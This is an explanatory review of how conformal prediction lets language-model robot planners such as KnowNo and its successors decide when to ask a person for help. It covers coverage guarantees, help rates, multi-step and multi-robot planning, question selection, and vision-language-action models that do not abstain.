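A filter can delete the doubtful part of an answer and keep the rest, but a robot can't do the same with an action such as putting a bowl in the microwave. If it is unsure which action a person wants, it can ask. Ren and colleagues built a planner called KnowNo that uses split conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model chooses the next action from a text description of the scene, while other software detects the objects and moves the robot.

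### Two bowls and a microwave

A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction fits both, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

KnowNo turns the choice of action into a multiple-choice question to get a fixed list of options. The language model reads the list of objects, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes, then writes four different actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order, and asks the model to name the correct option with a single letter. An option's score is the probability the model gives its letter, so a high score means high confidence. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

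| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.06 |
| D. An option not listed here | 0.05 |
| E. Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 |

If calibration sets the threshold at 0.30, options A and B remain, and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model had given option A a probability of 0.86, only A could have reached the threshold, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

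The fifth option, "an option not listed here", ensures that the list always contains a correct choice, which a set of sampled free-text answers may not. It is the correct label when none of the model's four actions is right, and the calibration set includes such cases. If this option is in the prediction set, the person can tell the robot what to do instead. The robot has to ask even when this is the only option in the set, because it has no action to carry out.

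### From coverage to a finished task

The coverage guarantee extends to task completion because a person takes over whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one action. If the correct action is the only one in the set, the robot carries it out, and if there are others, the person picks the correct one. The task fails only if the correct action is missing from the set, and calibration limits how often that happens. With 85 percent coverage, the robot therefore completes at least 85 percent of tasks, and this guarantee is calibration-conditional.

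Some of the failures are harmless. If the set contains several actions and all are wrong, the person stops the robot before it acts.

The argument also depends on three things that the calibration doesn't check. First, the person must answer every question correctly, which the researchers assumed in all their experiments. Second, the text description of the scene must be accurate. In one experiment with toy food, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting them in the same scene. Third, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, including the one with the plastic bowl and the microwave, the researchers gave the robot the objects' positions and scripted its movements.

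New tasks also have to resemble the calibration examples. The researchers drew both from the same lists of scenes and instructions. The guarantee does not hold when the domain changes, as Derner (2026) points out in *CATWAY*, so a robot that moves to a different kitchen would need new examples. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

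Even in the same kitchen, the guarantee holds only on average over all instructions. In one test, a person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. The model scored the top one so highly that only one action remained, and KnowNo would have acted without asking. This counted as a success because the person did want the top drawer. But the researchers chose the intended drawer at random for such instructions, so the same bias would lead to the wrong drawer about half the time. The robot could still reach its overall target by doing better on clear instructions.

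The average also gives all failures the same weight, whether the robot brings the wrong soda or microwaves a metal bowl. Derner proposes a planner that assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, for example 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking an unnecessary question about a clear one. If asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, and the robot believes an instruction is either clear or unsafe, it should act only if it is at least 95 percent sure that the instruction is clear. KnowNo applies one threshold regardless of what could go wrong, and it has no option to refuse.

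### Plans with several steps

Many tasks take several actions, and a robot that is usually right about each one can still often fail at the whole task. If each step's set contains the correct action for that step 90 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, a three-step task will have the correct action in every set only 73 percent of the time.

A developer could instead aim for 96.7 percent coverage at each step, so that the three miss rates add up to at most 10 percent. This is safe but often too cautious, because misses tend to occur together on the hardest tasks. Calibrating on individual steps also has a theoretical problem, because steps from the same task are not exchangeable. What the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first.

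KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example. The task's score is the lowest confidence the model gives to a correct action at any step. If the correct actions have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.6. With 19 calibration tasks and α = 0.1, the threshold is the second-lowest score.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the robot encounters this same sequence during deployment. The table adds an invented confidence for the most plausible wrong action at each step.

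| Step | Correct action | Best wrong action | Actions kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | The robot acts |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 2 | The robot asks |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 1 | The robot acts |

The robot can apply the same threshold at every step without knowing how confident the model will be later, because the lowest of three numbers is at least 0.30 exactly when each of them is. So if the score for the sequence of correct actions reaches the threshold, the set at every step contains the correct action. With a threshold of 0.65, the second set would leave out the correct action, and the whole task would count as a miss even though the other two sets were right.

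The calibration sequences show what the robot sees when all its earlier steps were correct. In use, a mistake could lead to a scene unlike any of these, where the scores might be unreliable. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the task has already failed by then.

The method also works when several actions are acceptable, for example when the robot can pick up three blocks in any order. During calibration, the program follows the acceptable action with the highest confidence at each step. The robot has to do the same in use, so it lists the remaining actions from highest to lowest confidence, and the person has to choose the first acceptable one. If the person picks a later action because they prefer it, the robot may end up in situations that the calibration set doesn't represent. In a task with one step, the person can choose any acceptable action.

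Later planners such as *CoFineLLM* (2025) still score a task by its worst step. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) adapts this rule to robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, where routes vary in length, and adjusts the scores for the model's confidence at each step. When the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes, the share of routes with the correct move in every set was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. In buildings that the models had not seen in training, the share fell below the target for five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

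The worst-step rule produces larger sets. When a navigation model called DUET was tested in unfamiliar buildings with a 90 percent coverage target, a threshold from individual steps covered 85 percent of the steps on average and kept 2.6 possible moves. The worst-step rule covered 97 percent and kept 6.7 moves. Feliren and colleagues attribute the first method's shortfall to the dependence between steps, but the change of buildings is a more likely cause. On familiar routes, a threshold from individual steps should cover close to 90 percent of steps, though it can't guarantee covering every step of a route.

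### Blocks, bowls and toy food

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Each task had one step and one correct action, but the instructions were ambiguous in one of three ways. Some used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Others gave a vague number, such as "a few blocks", or a vague position, such as "next to the green bowl" when the person wanted the block on a particular side.

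The language model was PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023, so the results say little about how often a current model would need help. The researchers compared KnowNo with five alternatives:

- Simple Set uses the same probabilities and adds options, starting with the likeliest, until they sum to at least 1 − α.
- Ensemble Set does the same, but measures how often the model picks each option across 20 different prompts.
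- Prompt Set has the model write down which options might be correct.
- Binary has the model say whether it is certain.
- No Help always carries out the likeliest action.

With α = 0.15 and 200 trials per method and type of ambiguity, KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the 85 percent target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not meet the target consistently because they treat the model's probabilities as accurate. Prompt Set succeeded in only 35 percent of the tasks with vague positions.

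When the researchers varied the target, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set for the same success rate, by as much as 24 percent for the most ambiguous instructions. This is partly because Simple Set often adds unlikely options to reach its total. If the best option has a probability of 0.80 and the others have 0.06 or less, Simple Set needs a second option to reach 0.85 and has to ask, while KnowNo with a threshold of 0.30 would act. Ensemble Set sometimes did well, but it takes 20 times as much computation, and in some scenes the model never picked the correct option under any of the 20 prompts.

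The multiple-choice format mattered a great deal. The researchers also tried scoring each action by the probability of the whole sentence that describes it, with and without an adjustment for length. The table shows the average number of options in a set and the help rate at α = 0.15.

| Ambiguity | Single letter | Whole sentence | Sentence, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word | 1.18 options, 18% help | 1.33 options, 32% help | 1.35 options, 36% help |
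| Vague position | 2.23 options, 69% help | 2.50 options, 82% help | 2.67 options, 88% help |
| Vague number | 2.17 options, 79% help | 4.06 options, 100% help | 4.06 options, 100% help |

Sentence scores did worst where the options varied most in length, as expected if longer sentences get lower probabilities. But adjusting for length didn't help, so having the model choose between letters probably also gives better confidence estimates. The method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

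In the next experiment, a real robot arm sorted three toy food items in each trial. It was supposed to put food that a simulated person liked, such as carrots and eggs, on a blue plate and food the person disliked, such as doughnuts, on a green one. The model was given only some of the preferences and had to guess or ask about the rest. The researchers set α = 0.25 and ran 50 trials each with KnowNo and Simple Set. To make the comparison fair, they lowered Simple Set's nominal target to 58 percent, which gave it the same rate of planning errors as KnowNo in simulation.

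| | KnowNo | Simple Set | No Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Options per set | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |
| Steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a question | 92% | 100% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate compared with no help, but a person had to step in during 46 of the 50 trials and the robot still failed in 13. Such failures are expected because the target allows a wrong plan in a quarter of the tasks. With 50 trials, the observed success rate of 74 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 85 percent, so the close match to the target is partly luck. Without the lower nominal target, Simple Set would have asked for help at 87 percent of the steps.

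A smaller test used two robot arms that could each reach only part of the table, and every instruction was ambiguous. KnowNo succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine.

### In the kitchen

The last main experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with drawers, a microwave and bins for different kinds of waste. Each task took one step, but several actions were often acceptable. The researchers set α = 0.15 and again tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation. They also ran KnowNo with two other language models, without the physical robot.

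| Method and model | Correct plan | Task completed | Options per set | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help, PaLM-2L | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L trained on instructions | 86% | – | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 87% | – | 2.50 | 86% |

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action. It chose a correct action in 87 percent of trials, just above the target, but completed the task in only 76 percent, because the robot successfully carried out only about 86 percent of its actions.

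Most of the questions were unnecessary in principle. Only one of the seven equally common types of instruction left out something the robot had to know, as in "put the Coke in the drawer" when there were two drawers. In the other types, the wording and common sense were enough to determine the right action, or more than one action was acceptable. In one instruction, for example, the user mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, said that "it" was rotten, and asked the robot to throw it away. A planner that understood every instruction would have needed to ask in about one trial in seven. KnowNo asked in two out of three because PaLM-2L was often uncertain about instructions that a person would find clear.

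GPT-3.5's scores were even worse because the model favoured the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of what the options said. The program shuffles the options, so the correct one was often A or B and received a low probability. Calibration therefore set a more lenient threshold, which kept more options in each set. The robot still chose correctly in 87 percent of trials, but it asked for help in 86 percent of them instead of 67 percent.

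A robot with a useless score would therefore meet its target by asking nearly every time and leaving the decisions to a person. This makes the help rate at a given success rate a better measure of the planner's quality than the success rate alone.

### Smaller sets or fewer interruptions

Ren and colleagues wanted KnowNo to ask for as little help as possible, which they define as showing the person as few options as possible on average. They write on their project page that "the human help is minimal" because the sets of options are small. But a person may care more about how often the robot interrupts than about how many options each question has.

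In the kitchen experiment, training PaLM-2L on instructions reduced the average set from 2.22 to 1.86 options, but the robot asked for help just as often. The average fell mostly because there were fewer sets of three or four options, and the robot still asks when a set has two.

The claim about set size relies on a theorem in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). Among all rules with a given coverage, the one that keeps every option whose true probability exceeds a fixed threshold produces the smallest sets on average. But that rule doesn't always lead to the fewest questions. For example, suppose two actions have true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for half of the instructions, and four actions have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 for the other half. Both rules in the table have 95 percent coverage.

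| Rule | Options for the clearer half | Options for the vaguer half | Average | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every option with a probability of at least 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Keep only the likeliest option if it reaches 0.90, otherwise keep all | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 50% |

The first rule has the smallest possible average set, but the robot always asks. The second halves the number of questions by making each of them longer. *Introspective Planning*, a 2024 follow-up to KnowNo, infers from the theorem that such robots need the least human intervention. This doesn't follow, because a smaller average set can come with more questions. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) distinguishes set size from the help rate and sets a separate limit on the help rate.

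Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a score to keep the average set small while reducing the share of sets with more than one option. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, at 95 percent coverage. The usual threshold on probability gave sets of 2.43 options on average, and 67.5 percent of the sets had more than one. The new score raised the average slightly, to 2.48, but reduced that share to 58.7 percent. Coverage holds for any score, so a robot planner could use this one without losing its guarantee, though the tests did not include robots.

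Even the claim about average size holds only under narrow conditions. The model's probabilities must be the true ones, and exactly one action must be correct. GPT-3.5 does not meet the first condition because it prefers certain letters. The second fails when, for example, a person asks for a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite. Both may pass the threshold, and the robot then asks an unnecessary question. Ren and colleagues do not claim the smallest size when several actions are correct, as in the kitchen tasks and possibly the sorting tasks. KnowNo's calibration-conditional threshold also usually keeps somewhat more options than the target requires.

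The researchers claim that KnowNo's sets also have the smallest average size for plans with several steps, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem requires ranking complete sequences by their true probability, which is the product of the probabilities at each step if the steps are independent. KnowNo ranks them by their lowest confidence at any step. The sequence with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 has a product of 0.43. A sequence with 0.65 at all three steps has a product of only 0.27, yet KnowNo ranks it higher because its lowest value is 0.65 instead of 0.6. Using the lowest value lets the robot build its sets one step at a time, but doesn't guarantee the smallest sets.

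### If the person gives a wrong answer

People can misunderstand any question the robot asks, and the guarantee does not account for the wrong answers that result. In the kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of trials. If one in ten answers were wrong, up to 6.7 percent of tasks would fail as a result, and the guaranteed success rate would drop from 85 to about 78 percent. The sorting robot asked at 58 percent of steps, or about 1.7 times per three-item trial, so the same error rate could cause up to 17 percent of its trials to fail.

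The question a robot asks partly determines how often the answer leads to the right action. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, showed people photos of similar objects and an instruction such as "bring me a drink". People then answered a question about which object they meant, and a vision-language model used the answer to find it. The model found the right object 79.4 percent of the time when it phrased the question freely, and 73.7 percent when it had to ask about one feature of its own choice. The rate rose to 88.5 percent when a program picked the feature that best separated the objects and was easy for people to remember. Some of the failures may have come from the model's errors rather than the person's. KnowNo's lists of actions may also be easier to answer, but its experiments didn't test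 this because they assumed correct answers.

Simulations in which the helper never makes mistakes also overstate the benefit of asking. In a simulation by Feliren and colleagues, DUET reached its destination on 71.2 percent of routes without help and on 98.8 percent when it asked about every set with more than one move, a help rate of 68.7 percent. The helper was a program that knew the whole map. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a less reliable helper that names the true cause of a robot's failure 80 percent of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15 percent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies robots that check whether a person's correction is true before they act on it.

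Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. One approach would be to have real people answer the robot's questions during calibration and count their mistakes as failures. But a more lenient threshold would then not always be safer. It would keep the correct action in the set more often, but the robot would also ask about tasks it would have got right alone, and some of the answers would be wrong. KnowNo's ranking argument doesn't cover failures that can become more common as the threshold loosens. Learn Then Test could handle them, but it might return no threshold that meets the target.

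## Planners that ask fewer or better questions

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but asked for help more often with GPT-3.5. The choice of model can make a much larger difference. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) tested one planner for household robots with three language models. With a 90 percent target, the robots asked a person for help with 4.4 percent of their decisions when using GPT-3.5, 8.9 percent with Llama-3-8B and 25 percent with Llama-2-7B. With a 95 percent target, the rates rose to 8.1, 15.6 and 40 percent.

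The help rate depends on the threshold that calibration sets. Take two planners, each calibrated on 19 instructions with α = 0.1, so the threshold is the second-lowest confidence in a correct action. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 for the first planner and 0.15 for the second. If both planners then assign a confidence of 0.70 to the best action and 0.20 to the next best, the first planner acts and the second asks, although both have the same guarantee.

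Even if its score is perfect, a planner must still ask some questions. Suppose 40 percent of instructions fit two actions equally well, and the person wants only one of them. With α = 0.1, a planner that recognises all these instructions can guess on half of them, which makes it wrong on 10 percent of all instructions. It must ask about the other half, or 20 percent of all instructions. With α = 0.05, it must ask about 30 percent.

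### Reasoning about ambiguity before scoring

*Introspective Planning* improves KnowNo's score by having the model reason about the instruction before it chooses an option. The researchers first give the model 400 instructions, each with the actions that people marked as valid, and have it explain why those actions are valid. For a new instruction, a program retrieves the three most similar examples. The model reads them, proposes actions, and explains which ones fit the request and are safe. It then chooses an option letter, and calibration uses the letter probabilities, as in KnowNo.

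The calibration instructions must differ from those in the collection of examples. Otherwise the planner could retrieve a calibration instruction's own explanation, which gives away the answer.

The success rate here is the share of instructions for which the set contains the action the person wants. Three further measures describe the planner's behaviour:

- The overask rate is the share of unambiguous instructions about which the robot asks.
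- The overstep rate is the share of the robot's unassisted actions that are wrong. It is the error rate among answers, applied to actions.
- The exact set rate is the share of instructions for which the set contains every valid action and nothing else.

The table gives results for GPT-4 on 200 kitchen instructions. The calibrated planners had a target of 85 percent. In the uncalibrated planners, the model lists the options it considers valid, and the robot asks for help if there is more than one.

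| Planner | Success | Help rate | Overask | Overstep | Exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83.0% | 72.0% | 47.6% | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| Introspective, calibrated | 83.0% | 60.5% | 3.2% | 25.3% | 53.5% |
| Written list without introspection | 90.0% | 65.5% | 11.1% | 26.1% | 76.0% |
| Introspective, uncalibrated | 99.5% | 68.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 94.5% |

The introspective planner avoided nearly all the needless questions that KnowNo, the other calibrated planner, asked, but it took wrong actions almost as often. KnowNo acted unassisted on 28 percent of the instructions and was wrong on 37.5 percent of those, or 10.5 percent of all instructions. The introspective planner acted unassisted on 39.5 percent and was wrong on 25.3 percent of those, or 10 percent of all instructions. Its overstep rate is lower mainly because it acted more often.

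The uncalibrated introspective planner asked more questions than the calibrated one, but the extra questions were justified. The reported rates imply that 137 of the 200 instructions were ambiguous. The uncalibrated planner asked questions about 135 of these, and the calibrated planner asked about 119. Calibration aims for sets that miss the wanted action about 15 percent of the time, so a better score leads to fewer questions rather than more successes. The letter probabilities also seem to be a worse guide than the model's written list. The calibrated sets included an unsuitable action for 34.5 percent of instructions, compared with 9 percent for the uncalibrated sets.

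Without a threshold, a developer can't choose the success rate in advance, but can still bound it with labelled tests. If the planner succeeds in 199 of 200 tests, its true success rate is at least 97.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the tests weren't used to design it.

A robot with a high exact set rate can still ask unnecessary questions, because it also asks when the person would accept any of the valid actions.

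A second test added more hazards, such as a plastic tray next to an oven. With calibration, introspection reduced the overask rate from 51.3 to 6.4 percent and raised the exact set rate from 37.5 to 58.0 percent. Without calibration, the introspective planner's exact set rate was 93.0 percent. KnowNo's sets included an unsafe action for 7 percent of instructions, compared with 3 percent for the calibrated introspective planner and 0.5 percent for the uncalibrated one. All three rarely chose an unsafe action without asking for help (two, three and one times in 200, respectively), so these results can't show which is safest.

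The help rates from this second test are doubtful. The uncalibrated introspective planner reportedly asked for help on 67.5 percent of instructions and never on an unambiguous one, so at least 67.5 percent must have been ambiguous. But another method's overask rate of 1.3 percent implies that at least 75 of the 200 instructions were unambiguous, so at most 62.5 percent could have been ambiguous.

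### Training a model to produce smaller sets

*CoFineLLM* trains the model itself to need less help. For each training example, let p be the probability of the correct action, r the probability of the likeliest wrong action, and δ the current threshold. Training minimises the average of

−log p + λ · w · max(0, r − δ)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct action. The second penalises wrong actions that pass the threshold. The weight w is close to 1 if p is well above δ and close to 0 if p is well below it. λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.1 in the main experiment.

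Suppose δ = 0.2, the correct action has a probability of 0.6, and its strongest rival has a probability of 0.3. Both actions are in the set, so the penalty pushes the rival's probability down towards 0.2. If the correct action had a probability of only 0.05, w would be small, and training would focus on improving the model's accuracy before shrinking its sets.

The threshold δ changes as the model learns, so the program periodically recomputes it on 400 calibration missions. These missions influence the model through δ, so their scores are no longer exchangeable with those of new missions. A strict guarantee requires a fresh calibration set for the finished model. The paper describes one set of 400 calibration missions and allows, but does not require, a different set for the final threshold.

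The researchers trained Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world. At each step, the robot chose among six actions, such as turning, moving forward or picking up an object. Before training, the robot needed help at every step. The table compares training on cross-entropy alone with training that adds the penalty. Results for both methods are averages over three runs, and training with the penalty always used a 95 percent target.

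| Missions and target in use | Training | Options per set | Help rate | Missions without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 85% | Ordinary | 1.037 | 3.7% | 76.3% |
| | With penalty | 1.010 | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| Familiar, 95% | Ordinary | 1.138 | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| | With penalty | 1.109 | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| Familiar, 96% | Ordinary | 1.159 | 14.4% | 37.8% |
| | With penalty | 1.154 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
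| Unfamiliar, 95% | Ordinary | 1.131 | 11.7% | 58.9% |
| | With penalty | 1.072 | 6.0% | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which reduced the help rate at the 95 percent target from 100 to 12.7 percent. The penalty reduced it further to 9.7 percent. Even then, about half of the missions needed a person's help at least once, because a mission has many steps.

Training with an earlier loss, which Stutz and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2022, left the help rate at 100 percent. The pretrained model was so confident in wrong actions that small changes to the model hardly affected this loss, so training had no useful gradient. *CoFineLLM* credits the cross-entropy term in its own loss, which the earlier loss lacked, with avoiding the problem.

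The reported success rates are surprisingly high. With an 85 percent target, the penalised model succeeded on 97 percent of missions. Calibration on 400 missions should give coverage within a few points of that target. Success may be higher because robots can often reach the same goal by different routes, so a mission can succeed even when the prediction set omits the reference action.

The unfamiliar missions involved traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars on a smaller grid. The researchers kept the threshold from the original missions, and the penalised model succeeded on 98.1 percent of the 80 new ones, although the guarantee does not cover this shift. Both models also completed more missions without help than before, which suggests that the new missions were easier, perhaps because the smaller grid shortened routes. The test therefore provides little evidence about performance on harder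 unfamiliar missions.

### Teams of robots

In the method by Wang and colleagues, the robots in a team choose their actions in turn, and each robot's model is given the choices already made. With 28 possible actions per robot, a team of 15 needs 15 × 28 = 420 scores per time step. If the planner instead treated the team as one robot and chose a combined action for everyone, there would be 784 combinations for two robots and about 5 × 10^21 for 15.

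As in KnowNo, the score of a calibration mission is the model's lowest confidence in a correct action, here across all robots and time steps. Each robot builds its own prediction set, so the person knows which robot needs help. But a larger team makes more choices, which tends to reduce the lowest confidence, so the threshold may have to be more lenient for missions with many robots.

The researchers tested 110 simulated missions with teams of 1 to 15 robots, drawing 30 new calibration missions for each test mission. With GPT-3.5, the success rate was 94.6 percent for a 90 percent target and 96.6 percent for a 95 percent target. The second figure is close to the predicted average coverage of 30/31, or 96.8 percent, which follows from the threshold for a 95 percent target being the lowest of the 30 calibration scores.

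For two robots, the researchers also ran the planner that scores all 784 combinations. With Llama-3-8B and a 90 percent target, it had a help rate of 30 percent and took 24 minutes per plan. When the robots chose in turn, these figures fell to 8 percent and 4 minutes. Some of the drop in help rate may come from counting, since one combined action covers two individual choices. But an 8 percent help rate per choice would mean questions in at most 16 percent of time steps, which is still well below 30 percent.

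Having the model suggest a short list of combined actions is faster but works badly for larger teams. GPT-3.5's list of four included a valid one in 95 percent of steps for one robot, 48 percent for three and 20 percent for ten. Longer lists hardly helped for three robots.

Before asking a person, the robots can try choosing again in a different order. In one mission, the first robot was unsure whether to go to a bottle of water or the closed fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, only the fridge remained in its set. One retry removed the need for help in two of five such missions.

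Wang and colleagues argue that retries preserve the guarantee because the order can also vary in the calibration missions. That argument works for an order chosen without looking at the prediction sets. But the robots retry because a set has several options and stop once every set has only one, which raises the same problem as stopping a debate at the first round that leaves one option. The main success tests allowed no retries, so they do not show whether retries preserve the guarantee.

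Robots in a team can also help each other by sharing what they see. In *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two robots in a simulated home each had three questions to answer, such as whether the washing machine was on. When one robot sees an object, a language model judges whether the object is the other robot's target or is likely to be near that target. The robot sends a message only if the model's confidence in that judgement reaches a threshold set by calibration.

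On 420 questions in 70 homes, the robots answered 68 percent correctly. Robots that explored by a fixed rule and exchanged no messages took twice as long to reach 65 percent. The robots that exchanged messages finished in 445 seconds on average instead of 594. Sending messages without the confidence filter worked about as well as not communicating, because misleading tips sent robots to the wrong rooms. Sending the same number of tips about randomly chosen objects was no better.

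The results show that filtering messages helps, but the filter does not provide the coverage guarantee that the paper states. To include 90 percent of correct judgements, a confidence threshold has to lie near the 10th percentile of the calibration scores. As described, *CommCP* uses the 60th percentile for targets and the 82nd for related objects, so only about 40 and 18 percent of similar judgements would pass. A strict filter may suit this task, since a bad tip wastes the other robot's time. But to guarantee that most messages are correct, the method would have to control the error rate among the messages it sends, as a system that can abstain must do for the answers it gives. The experiments also did not compare the calibrated threshold with one chosen by hand.

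### Choosing the question that narrows the options most

KnowNo asks the user to pick from a list of the remaining actions. This works when the choice is between two bowls, but with dozens of candidates it is better to ask a question that rules out many at once. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) choose the question expected to leave the smallest prediction set.

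Suppose a player has to guess which of eight equally likely animals someone is thinking of: a dolphin, killer whale, blue whale, walrus, zebra, tiger, lion or elephant. For simplicity, assume each answer rules out every animal that doesn't fit.

| Question | Animals left after yes | Animals left after no | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a sea mammal? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Does it have stripes? | 2 | 6 | (2/8 × 2) + (6/8 × 6) = 5 |
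| Is it a lion? | 1 | 7 | (1/8 × 1) + (7/8 × 7) = 6.25 |

The first question is best because it leaves four animals whatever the answer. A question about stripes might leave only two, but it is three times as likely to leave six.

In the real system, a language model's probabilities determine which animals remain. For each possible question, the system samples a few animals, works out the answer for each, and averages the sizes of the resulting prediction sets. The usual alternative is to choose the question that most reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated directly from the model's probabilities. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B and a fixed list of questions, entropy barely changed during the game, while the average set shrank as the model gained information.

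The theoretical reason for using set size is that it gives an upper limit on the true entropy, but the limit is loose. With 20 possible animals, α = 0.1 and 100 calibration examples, the limit is about one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, even when every set contains a single animal.

Calibration is also difficult because the same series of questions and answers rarely occurs twice. Chan and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each number of questions asked, using conversations with random questions or with questions that the model suggests. When deployed, the system selects questions by prediction set size, so its conversations are not exchangeable with the calibration conversations. Coverage fell below the target in several tests, and the method does not guarantee that the final guess is right.

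In the main experiment, one copy of Llama-3.1-8B tried to identify another copy's secret animal from 20 candidates, asking at most 20 questions. The table shows its success rate and average number of questions over five runs.

| Questions | Answers | Chosen by entropy | Chosen by set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Yes or no | 29%, 10.7 questions | 29%, 11.3 questions |
| Fixed list | Full sentences | 71%, 13.8 questions | 83%, 8.9 questions |
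| Written by the model | Yes or no | 31%, 11.4 questions | 37%, 11.9 questions |
| Written by the model | Full sentences | 65%, 10.0 questions | 83%, 10.6 questions |

Set size was clearly better when the answers were full sentences. Both methods did poorly with yes-or-no answers, although five questions that each halve the candidates are enough to identify one of 20 animals. With yes-or-no answers, Uncertainty of Thought, a method that looks several questions ahead, succeeded 57 percent of the time, while the paper's own method succeeded only 37 percent of the time. The paper instead compares the 57 percent with the 83 percent its method reached with full-sentence answers.

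Choosing good questions mattered most early in the game. With full-sentence answers and the fixed list, random questions did about as well as chosen ones from the seventh question on.

When Qwen2.5-7B or Phi-3-small wrote the questions, the method did no better than simply having the model suggest its next question. In many calibration conversations, these models had already guessed the animal with a question such as "Is the animal a dolphin?" After a yes, their confidence in the right answer was close to 1, so the threshold became too strict for conversations in which the animal was still unknown.

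Chan and colleagues also tested the method on medical exam questions, with one model as the doctor and another as the patient. In internal medicine and paediatrics, choosing questions by set size gave more accurate diagnoses than choosing them by entropy. In neurology, accuracy was similar, and coverage was below the target, probably because only 36 cases were available for calibration. The researchers made the list of possible questions for each case from the known facts about the patient, so the system only had to put useful questions in a good order, whereas a doctor also has to think of them.

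## Robots that are unsure whether they can carry out the action

KnowNo and the planners that followed it choose an action described in words and leave the movement to other software, which their guarantees do not cover. Many newer robots have no separate list of actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs movements of the arm and gripper.

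A robot told to "put the block in the hole" may be unable to tell which of two holes the person means. It may also be unable to fit the block into either of them. If the person answers "the left one", the robot can choose the correct hole, but it still needs more training or someone to take over if it can't insert the block.

VLAs don't reliably stop in either situation. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, trace this to the training data. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contains no examples in which the robot should do nothing.

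The researchers tested six models in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. With an empty instruction, all six started moving in every trial, and five of them completed some task in 30.5 to 94 percent of trials. Two versions of Nvidia's GR00T model also completed a task in 61 to 73 percent of trials when the instruction described an impossible action. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models. Training GR00T to hold still when it had no task prevented it from completing tasks on empty or meaningless instructions, but it still started moving when the instruction was impossible.

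### Checking what each movement would lead to

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, have the robot predict the results of its movements before it makes any. They tested the method with a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into a sequence of movements. The method should also suit VLAs that can generate varied movements. It works as follows:

1. The policy generates ten possible movement sequences for the next phase of the task, such as grasping or placing.
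2. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images, predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A Gemini model describes each outcome in a sentence. The program merges identical outcomes and adds the option "none of the above".
4. Another Gemini model lists what the person might mean, gives each intention a probability, and estimates how well each option fits each intention.
5. The program combines these numbers and keeps the options that reach a calibrated threshold.

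The combined probability of an option is

P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

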